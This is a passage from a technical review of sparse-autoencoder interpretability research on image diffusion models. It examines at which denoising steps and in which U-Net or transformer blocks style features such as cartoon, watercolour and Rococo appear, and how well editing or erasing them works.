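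Another reason to doubt the early result is that the early SAE was trained on the first step, when the input is pure noise, but its features were applied for about 20 steps. Yeung and colleagues compared the middle block's activations across all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found a short early group of similar steps, roughly the first 10 to 15, followed by a long group that differed mainly in scale. If version 1.4 behaves the same way, the early edits continued for 5 to 10 steps into the second group. Adding the middle stage's cartoon direction during the early steps could test this.

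### Why a feature can be active throughout but work mainly in the middle

Global features appear at the first denoising step as well as at later ones. This seems to conflict with what Tinaz and colleagues suggest, that style emerges after layout. But the model has the prompt from the first step, so it can represent "cartoon" long before there is anything to draw as a cartoon. How it can use that information depends on the state of the picture.

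The diffusion formula explains part of the difference. At any step, the model's estimate of the noise $\hat\epsilon$ implies a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

If an edit changes the noise estimate by $\delta$, the guess changes by

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\delta$$

The square root is 3 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.1, 1 when it is 0.5, and about 0.33 when it is 0.9. The same change in the network's output therefore moves the guess nine times as far at 0.1 as at 0.9. Late edits are weak partly because little noise is left to remove.

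An early edit changes the model's guess a lot, but the guess is still blurry, so the edit mostly affects the large shapes the model is working on. After the edit stops, the model follows a prompt that doesn't mention cartoons for about 30 more steps, which can undo any style the edit introduced. In the middle stage, the objects are in place but their surfaces aren't finished, and only about 10 steps remain afterwards. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A simple test would compare a cartoon edit that runs from the early stage through the middle stage with one made only in the middle stage.

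Results from Yeung and colleagues support the claim about late edits. They took 290 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, started a picture with the first prompt and switched to the second at one of four points. They then used LPIPS to measure how much the edited region had changed. Its 90th percentile was 0.63 for a switch at step 9 of 50, 0.40 at step 19, 0.15 at step 29 and 0.04 at step 39. Changing the prompt for the last fifth of the process left nine pictures out of ten almost the same, so adding one style feature there would probably do little.

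Features can also be easiest to interpret at some steps and most useful for editing at others. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) added noise to photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and trained separate SAEs at noise levels up to 500 out of 1,000. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they measured how much the class labels varied among the ten pictures that activated it most. For pet breeds, the labels varied least at level 25, when the picture was almost clean. For the broader objects of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, they varied least at level 200. These levels fall in or next to the stage where Tinaz and colleagues could hardly change a picture.

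At level 25, *Revelio* also found features that were most active on sketches or on objects against a white background. So a feature can respond to something like style at a step where adding a style feature has little effect. However, the study didn't cover the noisiest half of the process. It also averaged the activations over the grid before training, so its features have no activation maps. Its purity score, the standard deviation of the class numbers, is crude because two classes with neighbouring numbers count as similar even if they look nothing alike.

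### One dictionary for many steps

The most direct way to compare denoising stages is to add the same direction at each one. Surkov and colleagues could do this because they reused their one-step SAEs, without further training, in four-step SDXL Turbo and the ordinary 20-step SDXL model.

They tested 100 randomly generated pictures, using SAEs with 160 active features per location. Explained variance stayed high throughout denoising, so the dictionary could reproduce the activations at steps it wasn't trained on. This may be easier for a dictionary trained on a one-step model, because that model produces layout, objects and style in a single pass. A dictionary trained on only the first of 50 steps would have less to learn from.

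They also compared each step's SAE code with the code from the step before. The set of active features settled quickly, and successive codes then overlapped strongly for most of the process. Small changes can still add up, so the features active at the end may differ from those active at the beginning. Suppose each code has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one before, an angle of about 18 degrees. After five steps in the same direction, the last code would be about 90 degrees from the first, with almost no overlap. Comparing the first code with every later one would show how far they drift.

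Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL with 25 steps and added features during different parts of the process. Some edits lasted only five steps, while others began at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end. They used both kinds of edit to add a "cartoon" feature and an "evil" feature over the whole grid. Across all the features they tried, editing from beginning to end changed the pictures most, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1 started to take effect later than features from down.2.1.

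That last result means the best steps for changing a style depend on where the feature is in the network. The experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 covered only the middle of the U-Net, so it can't show which steps work best in the rest of the model. The SDXL results, though, come from looking at a few example pictures, which nobody scored for style. Running the 1,000-prompt test with these features and five-step edits would remove the problem of replacement features.

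One-step SDXL Turbo has no early or late steps. Surkov and colleagues think the order Zhang and colleagues found across steps appears across its blocks instead, with composition first and material and style later.

### Separating what lasts from what is new

Features that stay active for many steps make it hard to tell when something entered the picture. If a watercolour signal appears at step 10 and remains, an ordinary SAE encodes it at every later step. Yeung and colleagues designed their SAE to separate content that persists across steps from content that is new at each step.

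They recorded the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, roughly ten steps apart. Much of the content did carry over. Simply assuming that nothing had changed since the previous point explained 57 percent of the variation in the later activations, and a fitted linear prediction explained 67 percent. They subtracted this prediction:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at point $i$, after rescaling, and $r_i$ is the part that the previous activation didn't predict. The SAE receives the first activation and the five remainders as one long vector. Each feature therefore has a single activation for the whole process at a given location, and its direction has six parts, $u_0$ to $u_5$. To see what the feature adds to the model over time, they run the prediction forwards:

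$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

In the watercolour example, the feature needs only one large part, at the point where the signal appears. The matrices $W_i$ carry the signal forward from there. Without the subtraction, the feature would have to represent the same signal again at every later point.

With the subtraction, the features became much more specific to one time. Of these features, 64 percent had at least three fifths of their effect between two neighbouring points, compared with 4 percent for an SAE trained on the unaltered activations. Some of this gap comes from the measure, which uses the same linear prediction as the training. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between neighbouring points instead, the figures were 59 and 37 percent. By that measure, 45 percent of their features changed most between the first two points, within about the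 first ten steps.

They tested the timing with the prompt switches described above. Using the five features whose activations changed most, they identified the right switch point out of four in 60 percent of cases. With the SAE trained on unaltered activations, the figure was 25 percent, the same as choosing at random. Separate SAEs for each step can also locate a change well, but they can't be used to track one feature from step to step.

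TIDE instead adjusts the SAE's input according to the denoising step, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for all steps and several blocks.

Better timing did not clearly lead to better editing. At an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original picture, Yeung and colleagues' method raised CLIP similarity by 0.34 on the scale they used. At the same distance, adding the average difference between the two pictures' activations, without an SAE, raised it by 0.32. A dictionary trained on the first point and reused at the others raised it by 0.25. The margins of error overlap so much that these differences could be due to chance.

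These results don't yet show when a style feature appears during denoising. The three features the researchers illustrate relate to women, houses with lawns, and necklaces on display stands. They considered only features active at 5 to 35 percent of all locations, which would exclude a cartoon feature active at every location in 2 percent of pictures. The prompt pairs include style changes, but the timing results combine them with changes to objects, poses and backgrounds. When the researchers tried to identify the kind of change from five features, the result was close to chance. The full activations did slightly better and were more informative early in denoising than late. Repeating the timing test on the style pairs alone would show whether style changes also appear in these features mainly in the middle steps.

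## Which blocks of a U-Net carry style?

In SDXL Turbo, the block most closely tied to colour and texture is up.0.1, in the upsampling half of the U-Net. Users called it the "style" block before anyone trained an SAE on it. But researchers found features for cartoons and anime in down.2.1, which users call the "composition" block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a cartoon feature from the middle of the network was enough to change a picture's look. Which block carries style therefore depends partly on the model, and partly on whether "style" means colour and texture or the way a picture's contents are drawn.

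### Four blocks and their proposed roles

Before researchers had SAEs for image generators, they suspected that different layers affected different aspects of an image. In *P+* (2023), Voynov and colleagues gave different layers of a denoiser different versions of the prompt, and found that some sets of layers were better for controlling styles and others for controlling objects.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues' *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (2024), the first version of *One-Step is Enough*, looked for a similar division in SDXL Turbo. To choose where to train their SAEs, the researchers removed the updates of the 11 cross-attention blocks, one block at a time, and compared the resulting images for five prompts.

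The researchers singled out four blocks, which run in the order down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. Removing down.2.1 changed the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Removing up.0.0 removed some local detail but left the composition mostly intact. Most of the colour and texture seemed to come from up.0.1, and the effect of mid.0 was difficult to describe. The researchers later proposed, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 sets the composition, mid.0 adds abstract semantics, up.0.0 adds detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style.

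The names "composition block" and "style block" came from SDXL users, and the researchers credit a YouTube video by Matteo Spinelli. The researchers knew these names when they judged the pictures by eye, which may have influenced what they saw. Removing a block also removes everything that later layers depend on from it. If the colours disappear, that shows later layers need the block's output to produce them, but the block's features may still represent something else.

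### Light and shadow at the barbecue

The researchers then looked at individual features in the picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. For each block, they took the nine features with the highest average activation and strengthened or weakened each one in proportion to its activation map.

The features in down.2.1 were easy to match to the prompt. One was active on the sloth and another on the tuxedo. Weakening feature 4608 removed umbrellas and tents, and weakening feature 4539 altered the sloth's face, which had looked like 3D animation.

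In up.0.1, the features related more to how the scene looked. Strengthening feature 2727 added light and weakening it added shadow, while feature 500 did the reverse. Feature 3936 shifted colours towards orange when strengthened and towards blue when weakened. Feature 2314 affected the texture and colour of the animal's hair, and three others mainly contributed to the glowing lights in the background. None of these features directly matched a phrase in the prompt, although Surkov and colleagues suspect that the light and shadow features were related to the words "a cinematic shot".

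These edits add $\beta\, S_{ij} f$ to the update at each location, where $S_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there and $\beta$ sets the strength. The feature already contributes about $S_{ij} f$, so $\beta = -1$ would remove it. The researchers describe turning off features in down.2.1, but they used $\beta = -6$. This leaves about $-5\,S_{ij} f$, which pushes the picture in the opposite direction, five times as hard as the feature originally did. If they used similar strengths in up.0.1, it is less surprising that weakening a shadow feature produced light. The direction seems to run from light to shadow, but the edit doesn't show what the picture would look like without the feature.

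Features 500 and 2727 might be two ends of one scale, like the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found in language models. Measuring the angle between the two features' directions would be an easy check.

The other two blocks showed little sign of style. In up.0.0, features were active on details such as buttons, collars and the tops of tents. Many features in mid.0 were active at particular positions, such as the left side of an animal's face, and one was active mostly along the border of the image, like the context-free features in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most edits to mid.0 had very subtle effects.

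### Testing the roles on more features

One picture with nine features per block could easily mislead, so Surkov and colleagues designed three tests for larger samples.

For the texture test, they gave the model an empty prompt and replaced everything a block would have added with a single feature, at the same strength everywhere:

$$D'_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu\, f$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average activation at locations where it is active, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable strength, normally 1. The factor $k$ is the number of features usually active at a location, and multiplying by it compensates for the absence of the other features. The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the resulting picture and the word "texture".

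The colour test measures whether a feature is active on areas of similar colour. It calculates an average colour from ten pictures that strongly activate the feature, giving more weight to pixels with higher activation. It then uses the same weights to measure how far the pixels' colours are from this average, on a scale from 0 to 765. A low score means that the feature is active mainly on areas of one colour.

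The third test compares how much the picture changes where the feature is active and where it isn't. The table gives this as a ratio, so 3 means the active area changed three times as much.

| Block | Texture score | Colour score | Ratio when strengthened ($\beta = 5$) | Ratio when weakened ($\beta = -5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
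| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Random pictures | 0.13 | 90.7 | – | – |

All three tests single out up.0.1. It has the highest texture score, the lowest colour score and the most local effects.

The texture score of up.0.1 is higher than the 0.18 for photographs of real textures. This is probably due more to the measure than to the block, because CLIP may match a photograph of bricks better with "bricks" than with "texture". Adding the same vector everywhere may also favour repetitive pictures. But the same method often produced recognisable scenes when applied to down.2.1, so the method alone can't explain the textures from up.0.1.

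Features within a block also differ widely. The standard deviation of the colour score is 20.6 in up.0.1 and 14.9 in down.2.1. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random up.0.1 feature would be less tied to one colour than a random down.2.1 feature about three times in ten. The top prompts for a small random sample of up.0.1 features also vary. One feature's prompts describe a Navajo rug and a kilim pillow, which share a kind of pattern. Another feature's prompts describe a patriarch and Angela Merkel speaking to the press, so that feature seems to represent a situation more than a colour or texture.

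Neither score measures style itself. A feature for oil painting that is active on blue skies, green fields and pink faces would get a poor colour score, however well it represented oil paint.

The ratios rise in the order in which the blocks run. A change made in down.2.1 passes through more subsequent layers than one made in up.0.1, and attention in those layers can spread it over the image. The local effects of up.0.1 may therefore come as much from its late position as from its role.

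### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues also tested which blocks contribute to particular kinds of edit. Their benchmark, RIEBench, adapts an existing image-editing benchmark by moving features between two pictures while the model generates them.

Each test starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one for a photograph of a clown with colourful hair and one for a pixel-art version of the same clown. The photograph is the picture to edit, and the pixel-art version supplies the features. The model generates both images while the SAEs record which features are active.

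A segmentation network then outlines the relevant area in each picture, such as the two animals when the edit turns a bunny into a pig. Style edits use the whole grid instead. The researchers average each feature's activation over the chosen area and the denoising steps, then rank the features by the difference in this average between the two pictures. The top-ranked features are the most characteristic of the picture that supplies them.

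Finally, the model regenerates the first picture while the program adds the top-ranked features and, for most kinds of edit, subtracts the lowest-ranked ones. The project's web page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, shows examples with 1 to 64 transferred features.

Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1. This supports its reputation for carrying style, but the number of features doesn't show how much each one contributes. At the same $\beta$, strengthening a feature in down.2.1 changed the pixels more than strengthening one in up.0.1, so a few features from down.2.1 could matter more than many from up.0.1. Since up.0.1 also features prominently in background edits, the results suggest that it affects the appearance of large areas in general.

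Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with two alternatives: transferring individual neurons (single numbers in the activation vectors), and activation steering, which adds a direction computed from the activations without an SAE. SAE features gave the best results in every category except deleting objects. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, they report, as a laptop did in an image of a lion sitting at a table. They still describe steering as highly effective, so part of the case for SAEs is that people can see which features an edit uses.

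The method may put style edits at a disadvantage. According to the caption of the clown example, style edits add each feature with the same value at every location, but according to the paper's list of procedures, features keep their original positions. The researchers concluded that they should have used fewer features in the clown example, and probably less strength.

Suppose a painter's style consists of one texture for skies and another for faces. The sky and the face each cover a quarter of the picture, and each texture's feature is active only in its own region, with an activation of 4. Averaged over the grid, each feature has an activation of 1. Transferring the style evenly would give the sky a quarter of its usual texture and an equal amount of face texture. Increasing the strength would make both problems more visible, because it strengthens the wrong texture along with the right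 one.

The same paper says that switching on up.0.1 features at every location doesn't seem to be a good strategy, because they usually act locally. To show a better use, the researchers marked areas by hand and changed their textures one at a time, leaving the rest of the picture alone.

### One image-wide feature or many local ones?

These local effects seem to conflict with the image-wide features of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tinaz and colleagues found features that activate evenly across the image in all three blocks they studied. They could also predict a picture's layout from any of those blocks, so they saw no strong specialisation for composition.

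Part of the conflict comes from the word "local". In SDXL Turbo, a feature's effect is local if the picture changes mainly where the feature is active. A feature with local effects could still change the whole picture if it were active everywhere, but the locality test excluded such features. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* describes the active areas in up.0.1 as scattered, and those in mid.0 and up.0.0 as more concentrated. So a feature in up.0.1 can affect several parts of a picture even if it changes only the areas where it is active.

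The two groups also studied different blocks. Tinaz and colleagues chose the upsampling attention block closest to the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. Its nearest counterpart in SDXL is up.0.0, so their results provide little evidence about a block in the position of up.0.1.

Some styles are also clearly present in down.2.1. The top prompts for its feature 4998 describe a cartoon bee in a hat and a cartoon bear in a purple shirt, and those for feature 4074 describe anime characters. The features that Surkov and colleagues selected from up.0.1 include leopard print, tiger stripes and giraffe patterns. In their later conference slides, they summarize down.2.1 as "Change style / add object" and up.0.1 as "Change color/texture", so they now use the word "style" for down.2.1 instead of up.0.1.

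This makes sense if a style includes shape as well as colour. A cartoon bear, for example, has a simple outline and large eyes as well as flat colours. An early block can influence the bear's shape, while a late block that acts locally can do little more than recolour it. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt-switching examples, Picasso's style formed earlier than Monet's, which suggests a similar difference across denoising steps.

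It remains unclear whether the surface part of a style is one feature or many. A single watercolour feature could be active at every location. Or one feature could produce soft edges on leaves, another pale washes in the sky, and a third paper grain. All three would be active in the same picture because the word "watercolour" in the prompt can influence every location. The picture would look consistent even though no feature was equally active across all of it.

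A single cartoon direction changed pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so one direction can be enough to push a picture towards a style, but the model may not normally produce the style that way. If a dictionary contains many local features, the SAE may have created some of them by splitting a smoother signal, as Mencattini and colleagues found in an image-recognition model.

RIEBench's paired prompts could help test whether style is carried by a single feature or by a collection of local effects. A researcher could generate photographs and watercolours of many subjects and list the up.0.1 features whose activation differs most between the two media. A single feature would be favoured if the same one came first for every subject and covered nearly the whole grid. If the list changed with the subject and each feature covered only part of the picture, a collection of local effects would be more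 likely.

### One dictionary for all four blocks

Separate SAEs make blocks hard to compare, because their features don't correspond. *SharedSAE* uses one dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of the full SDXL model.

The updates of different blocks vary in size, so the method first divides each update by a typical size for its block, $\sigma_b$. It then applies a small correction to the rescaled update $x$:

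$$A_b(x) = x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_b V_b\, x$$

Each block has its own matrices $U_b$ and $V_b$, but their rank $r$ is only 16, so they can adjust the input in only a few directions. The same encoder then scores all the features for every block. A step-dependent adjustment to the scores makes a feature less likely to become active merely because the denoising step has changed. At each location, the 20 highest-scoring features remain active.

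Training includes a penalty when a block's average code differs from that of mid.0. This encourages the blocks to use the same features, so finding a feature in several blocks is partly a result of the training. Nor does a shared direction guarantee a shared effect. For a small change, the effect of feature direction $f$ on the denoiser's output is roughly

$$\sigma_b\, J_{b,t}\, f$$

where $J_{b,t}$ describes how the remaining layers respond to changes at block $b$ and step $t$. The same direction could therefore add a cartoon outline in one block and only alter a colour in another.

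The shared dictionary left 40.0 percent of the variation unexplained on average, compared with 49.2 percent for the separate SAEs from SDXL Turbo. It also had fewer parameters, 28.1 million instead of 104.9 million. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers ran the older SAEs on one-step pictures and the shared one on 50-step pictures. The older SAEs also did much worse here than in Surkov and colleagues' tests, where SAEs with 20 active features and a smaller dictionary left 21 to 34 percent unexplained. The difference is largest for down.2.1, with 55.7 percent unexplained in this comparison and 21.2 percent in the original tests. A fairer test would train four separate SAEs on the same 50-step data.

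The shared dictionary let the researchers follow concepts from block to block. For most concepts, down.2.1 had the largest share of the relevant activation throughout denoising, but its share generally fell while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. A block's share can grow even when its activation doesn't. For example, if activation fell from 8 to 4 in down.2.1 and stayed at 2 in up.0.1, the share of up.0.1 in their total would rise from 20 to 33 percent. But for trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the researchers also found individual up.0.1 features that became more active as features in down.2.1 became less active.

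The leading features within a block also changed. In down.2.1, the overlap between the top five features at a given step and the top five at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485. This fits Surkov and colleagues' finding that, when they edited SDXL, up.0.1 features took effect later than down.2.1 features. The examples of individual features giving way to others all involve objects, so they don't show whether a style moves from block to block in the same way.

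### What happened when researchers erased styles

*SharedSAE* also tests whether removing a concept's features removes the concept. It finds the features by comparing images from prompts that differ only in that concept, then picks the top ten in each block and subtracts their directions wherever they are active. General edits use a strength of 10, so they can push the features well past zero, although higher-ranked features get more weight and a cap limits the total change.

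The edit worked well for things with a clear location. On 142 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe images, a detector found exposed body parts in 59 of the original pictures. After the edit, it found them in one, which showed a bare foot. The best of five earlier methods left 16 such pictures. In a separate test on 139 pictures that had all triggered the detector, only one still did after the edit.

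Erasing objects had side effects. Removing a horse sometimes put a person with roughly the same outline in its place. Removing a green truck left some of its green in the background. One feature in mid.0 was active on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove one animal could affect the others.

Styles were harder to remove. The researchers tried to erase cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e (a Japanese style of woodblock print), Van Gogh and watercolour. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened the style further, but didn't fully erase it or reliably make the picture look like an ordinary photograph. They concluded that styles are spread over many features for colour, light, texture, contour and composition. In the cyberpunk pictures, for instance, neon light and reflections appeared on signs, roads, buildings and the distant street.

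The edits worked better on pictures generated from the prompts used to find the features. In those pictures, the cyberpunk and Monet styles became neutral, the watercolour washes largely disappeared, and most of Van Gogh's characteristic patterns went away. The flat colours and bold outlines of ukiyo-e became noticeably weaker. If each block had one general watercolour feature, the choice of prompts should matter less. The difference suggests that at least some of the selected features depend on the subject as well as the style, although the other pictures may have been harder to edit. The researchers judged the style results from example pictures and reported no scores.

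The choice of features also varies somewhat with the random seed. When the researchers repeated the search for eight kinds of object with different seeds, the overlap between the lists was 0.525, so two lists of ten shared about seven features. For the older one-step SAEs, the overlap was 0.737, or between eight and nine shared features. The researchers averaged over several seeds to reduce this variation, but did not report the overlap for styles.

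The search may filter out image-wide style features. Before choosing the top ten, the researchers exclude any feature whose activation frequency in a block exceeds 90 percent on 3,000 other prompts. This is a sensible way to avoid uninformative features, but they note that many of the strongly active cyberpunk features are spread across the picture and that the rule can easily remove them. For example, a feature for bright light could be weakly active in almost every picture and five times as active in a neon-lit street. The rule would exclude it even though its strength helped distinguish cyberpunk from an ordinary street scene.

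## Do the findings hold in diffusion transformers?

Only some of the findings have been confirmed in diffusion transformers so far. Researchers have found features for anime, watercolour and several other styles in these models, and changing just one feature sometimes removes a style from a picture. Nobody seems to have tested whether style edits work best in the middle steps in these models, or counted the features that are active across the whole image.

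If the features Tinaz and colleagues found reflect how diffusion models make pictures, and not just how a U-Net is built, similar features should appear in diffusion transformers.

### What changes without a U-Net

A U-Net's skip connections carry information around the middle of the network, and Tinaz and colleagues suspected that this was one reason their early layout edits needed so much strength. A diffusion transformer has no such detour. Every block reads from one running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own update to it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after block $\ell$ and $u_k$ is the update from block $k$, the stream after the last block $L$ is

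$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k$$

Adding $\beta f$ to $h_\ell$ therefore also adds $\beta f$ to the final stream and changes every later update. Later blocks can counteract the edit, but they receive no unedited copy of the image.

In models with separate text and image streams, such as Flux, an edit to one image feature can evidently fail because the text keeps supplying the same information. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) encountered this in *DifFRACT* with objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which Flux tends to paint red anyway. Suppressing a feature for red in the image stream raised the share of pictures with the requested colour from 36 to 56 percent. When they also suppressed three text-stream features linked to red objects, the share rose to 82 percent, but the object was destroyed in 14 percent of the pictures.

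A transformer also has no built-in coarse and fine levels, so any differences in what its blocks do have to come from training. Flux has 19 blocks with separate streams for text and image, followed by 38 in which they share one stream. Mazur and colleagues looked at features from three of the two-stream blocks. At layer 6, the image features responded mostly to edges and colours. At layer 12, they responded to objects, reflections and cast shadows. At layer 18, some features seemed to represent settings, such as tiled bathrooms and cities, and others seemed to represent the placement of objects.

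This is nearly the reverse of SDXL Turbo, where composition seems to come first and colour and texture last. The comparison is loose because the researchers showed only selected features and did not study the 38 remaining blocks, which could well contribute more to colour and texture.

### An anime feature in Flux

Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 18 of Flux-schnell, the fast version of Flux, using pictures generated in one step. Adding the SAE's features changed the pictures in recognisable ways. They suggest from these examples that their approach may extend to transformers, but their editing benchmark and comparison of blocks cover SDXL Turbo.

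Shabalin and colleagues studied the same model in more depth, again mostly at layer 18. Their SAEs take the residual stream as input, whereas those in the U-Net studies take each block's update. A style feature in their SAEs could therefore come from any block up to the layer studied.

Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance cut the share of dead features to under 30 percent. It also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in high-variance ones. If style accounts for little of the variance in the activations, rescaling might help the SAE find it.

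The researchers compared the SAEs with a method called ITDA, whose dictionary consists of actual activation vectors from the training data. ITDA adds a vector whenever the existing dictionary reconstructs it poorly. The two methods scored about equally on an automatic naming test. But when the researchers looked at the features themselves, they found that the SAE features mostly stood for objects, such as hats and faces, and the ITDA features for colours, textures and regions.

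The ITDA features were active at fewer locations than the SAE features, although one might expect features for general visual qualities to have broader maps than features for hats. So a feature's map may be a poor guide to whether it represents a quality or an object, at least when comparing two kinds of dictionary.

The anime feature is the clearest example of a style feature. It changed images for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Features were added only during the first five of seven denoising steps, because adding them at every step caused visible artefacts. Those five steps probably include both the period when layout forms and the period when style edits worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so we can't tell from this result which steps mattered. Subtracting features worked less well and removed only small details.

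### Rococo in PixArt

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained an SAE for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a transformer that receives the prompt through cross-attention. Each SAE covers all the denoising steps. Before encoding an activation vector, it stretches and shifts each number by an amount that depends on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

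This adjustment could remove the need for a dictionary feature that only marks the step. On new data, it lowered the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 but barely changed the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction, from 0.962 to 0.964.

Training on a random sixteenth of each picture's locations made more difference. Without the step adjustment, it raised the cosine similarity on new data from 0.935 to 0.962. Huang and colleagues think sampling helps because it reduces interference from features of the whole image. That would fit the idea that many locations share a signal, which a full grid repeats thousands of times. But neighbouring patches would resemble each other even without global features, so the improvement is weak evidence for them.

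They describe three levels of concept in PixArt: spatial ones such as "near", "far" and "shadow", classes such as "eagle", and finer details such as an eagle's beak. The closest to a style is Rococo, which they list as a class with the sub-features "house", "window" and "door". To find a concept, they collected 1,000 pictures that shared it, averaged their features, and looked for the image locations that best matched the average. This can show that PixArt represents Rococo buildings in a distinctive way, but not that there is a feature for Rococo or that the same features would respond to a Rococo chair.

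They also removed the Rococo style from a picture of a house by erasing or inverting the strongest features in the second-to-last block, which left a plain building without ornament. However, they chose the features by strength, not by any link to Rococo, so the edit may just have removed fine detail. They show the result as an example and give no style scores.

Their codes changed abruptly at the step when contours appeared, which agrees with the coarse-to-fine order in U-Nets. They did not separately measure when style appeared.

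### How Flux puts together a watercolour feature

An SAE can find a style feature but can't easily show what activates it. To do that, Mazur and colleagues used transcoders, which have the same parts as an SAE but predict a layer's output from its input. Here, the layers are the small networks inside each block that process every location or word fragment separately. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks of Flux-schnell, each with 49,152 features and the same kind of step adjustment as TIDE.

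To calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values for one picture. What remains between the two features is then linear, and the contribution is

$$A = z\,(g \odot \text{gate})\cdot f$$

where $z$ is the earlier feature's activation and $f$ is its direction. The gate is the amount by which the block scales each number before adding it to the stream, and $g$ describes how the later feature's score responds to changes in the stream. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Repeating the calculation for the contributing features gives a graph that leads back to the prompt and the noise.

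The graph for a watercolour feature at layer 11 of the image stream contained five style components and nothing related to the depicted object. Three were in the image stream, including one for clouds and steam and one for bright, multicoloured things. The other two were in the text stream and responded to phrases such as "light haze" and "pastel-colored".

This suggests how a U-Net could represent watercolour both in one feature and in many local ones. A model could have several simple features and a later one that combines them. The watercolour feature might then be active across the image even if the steam feature was not, but the researchers don't report how much of the image either one covers.

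The researchers strengthened and weakened the five components together on the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". The washes became looser or the portrait more realistic, and the cat remained. They present this as an illustration and did not score it. The graphs are also incomplete. For features in the image stream, the earlier features in a simplified graph accounted for 46 percent of the score on average, and much of the rest came from reconstruction errors and parts of the graph that the researchers left out.

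### When the text stops mattering

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at four noise levels and added up each stream's share of the contribution. They repeated this with Flux-dev, the slower version of Flux, and with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the table, a noise level of 0.75 means three parts noise to one part picture.

| Noise level | Flux-schnell, share from image stream | Flux-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
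|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

In both versions of Flux, the image stream takes over almost at once. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text still supplies more than a third of the total at the last noise level, so the best steps for an edit may differ even between transformers.

An intervention supported this pattern in Flux-schnell. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72 percent of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The researchers also suppressed the text features for watercolour on one prompt. Again, the early edit removed the style and the late one had no effect.

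This does not necessarily contradict the finding that style edits worked best in the middle of denoising, because the early Flux edit covers all of Tinaz and colleagues' early stage and over half of their middle one. The first two steps take the picture from pure noise to equal parts noise and picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard noise schedule, that point comes almost two thirds of the way through, inside their middle stage.

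The two experiments also changed different things. Tinaz and colleagues added a style to the image activations, whereas Mazur and colleagues suppressed the request for a style in the text. Once the request has reached the image stream, changing the text should have little effect, but editing the image stream directly might still work.

Colour appears early. The layer 6 features for red and white were most active in the first two steps, and those for lines and grids in the last two. This agrees with the experiments that switched prompts in U-Nets.

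### 150 dictionaries and a search box

*D-Scope*, by Xu and colleagues, covers 150 SAEs, far more than the other studies. They trained the SAEs on two small transformers that can produce a picture in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, at layers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26. At each layer they tried three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input or initializing the offset. Each SAE has 18,432 features. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs with 64 active features and an offset initialized to the average activation.

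| Layer | SANA-Sprint, explained variance | SANA-Sprint, features in use | Nitro, explained variance | Nitro, features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 35.0% | 99.97% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| 26 | 85.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |

The dictionaries that reconstruct best use the fewest features. The uncentred SAE that reached 99.97 percent with 1.5 percent of its features was also at layer 2 of Nitro.

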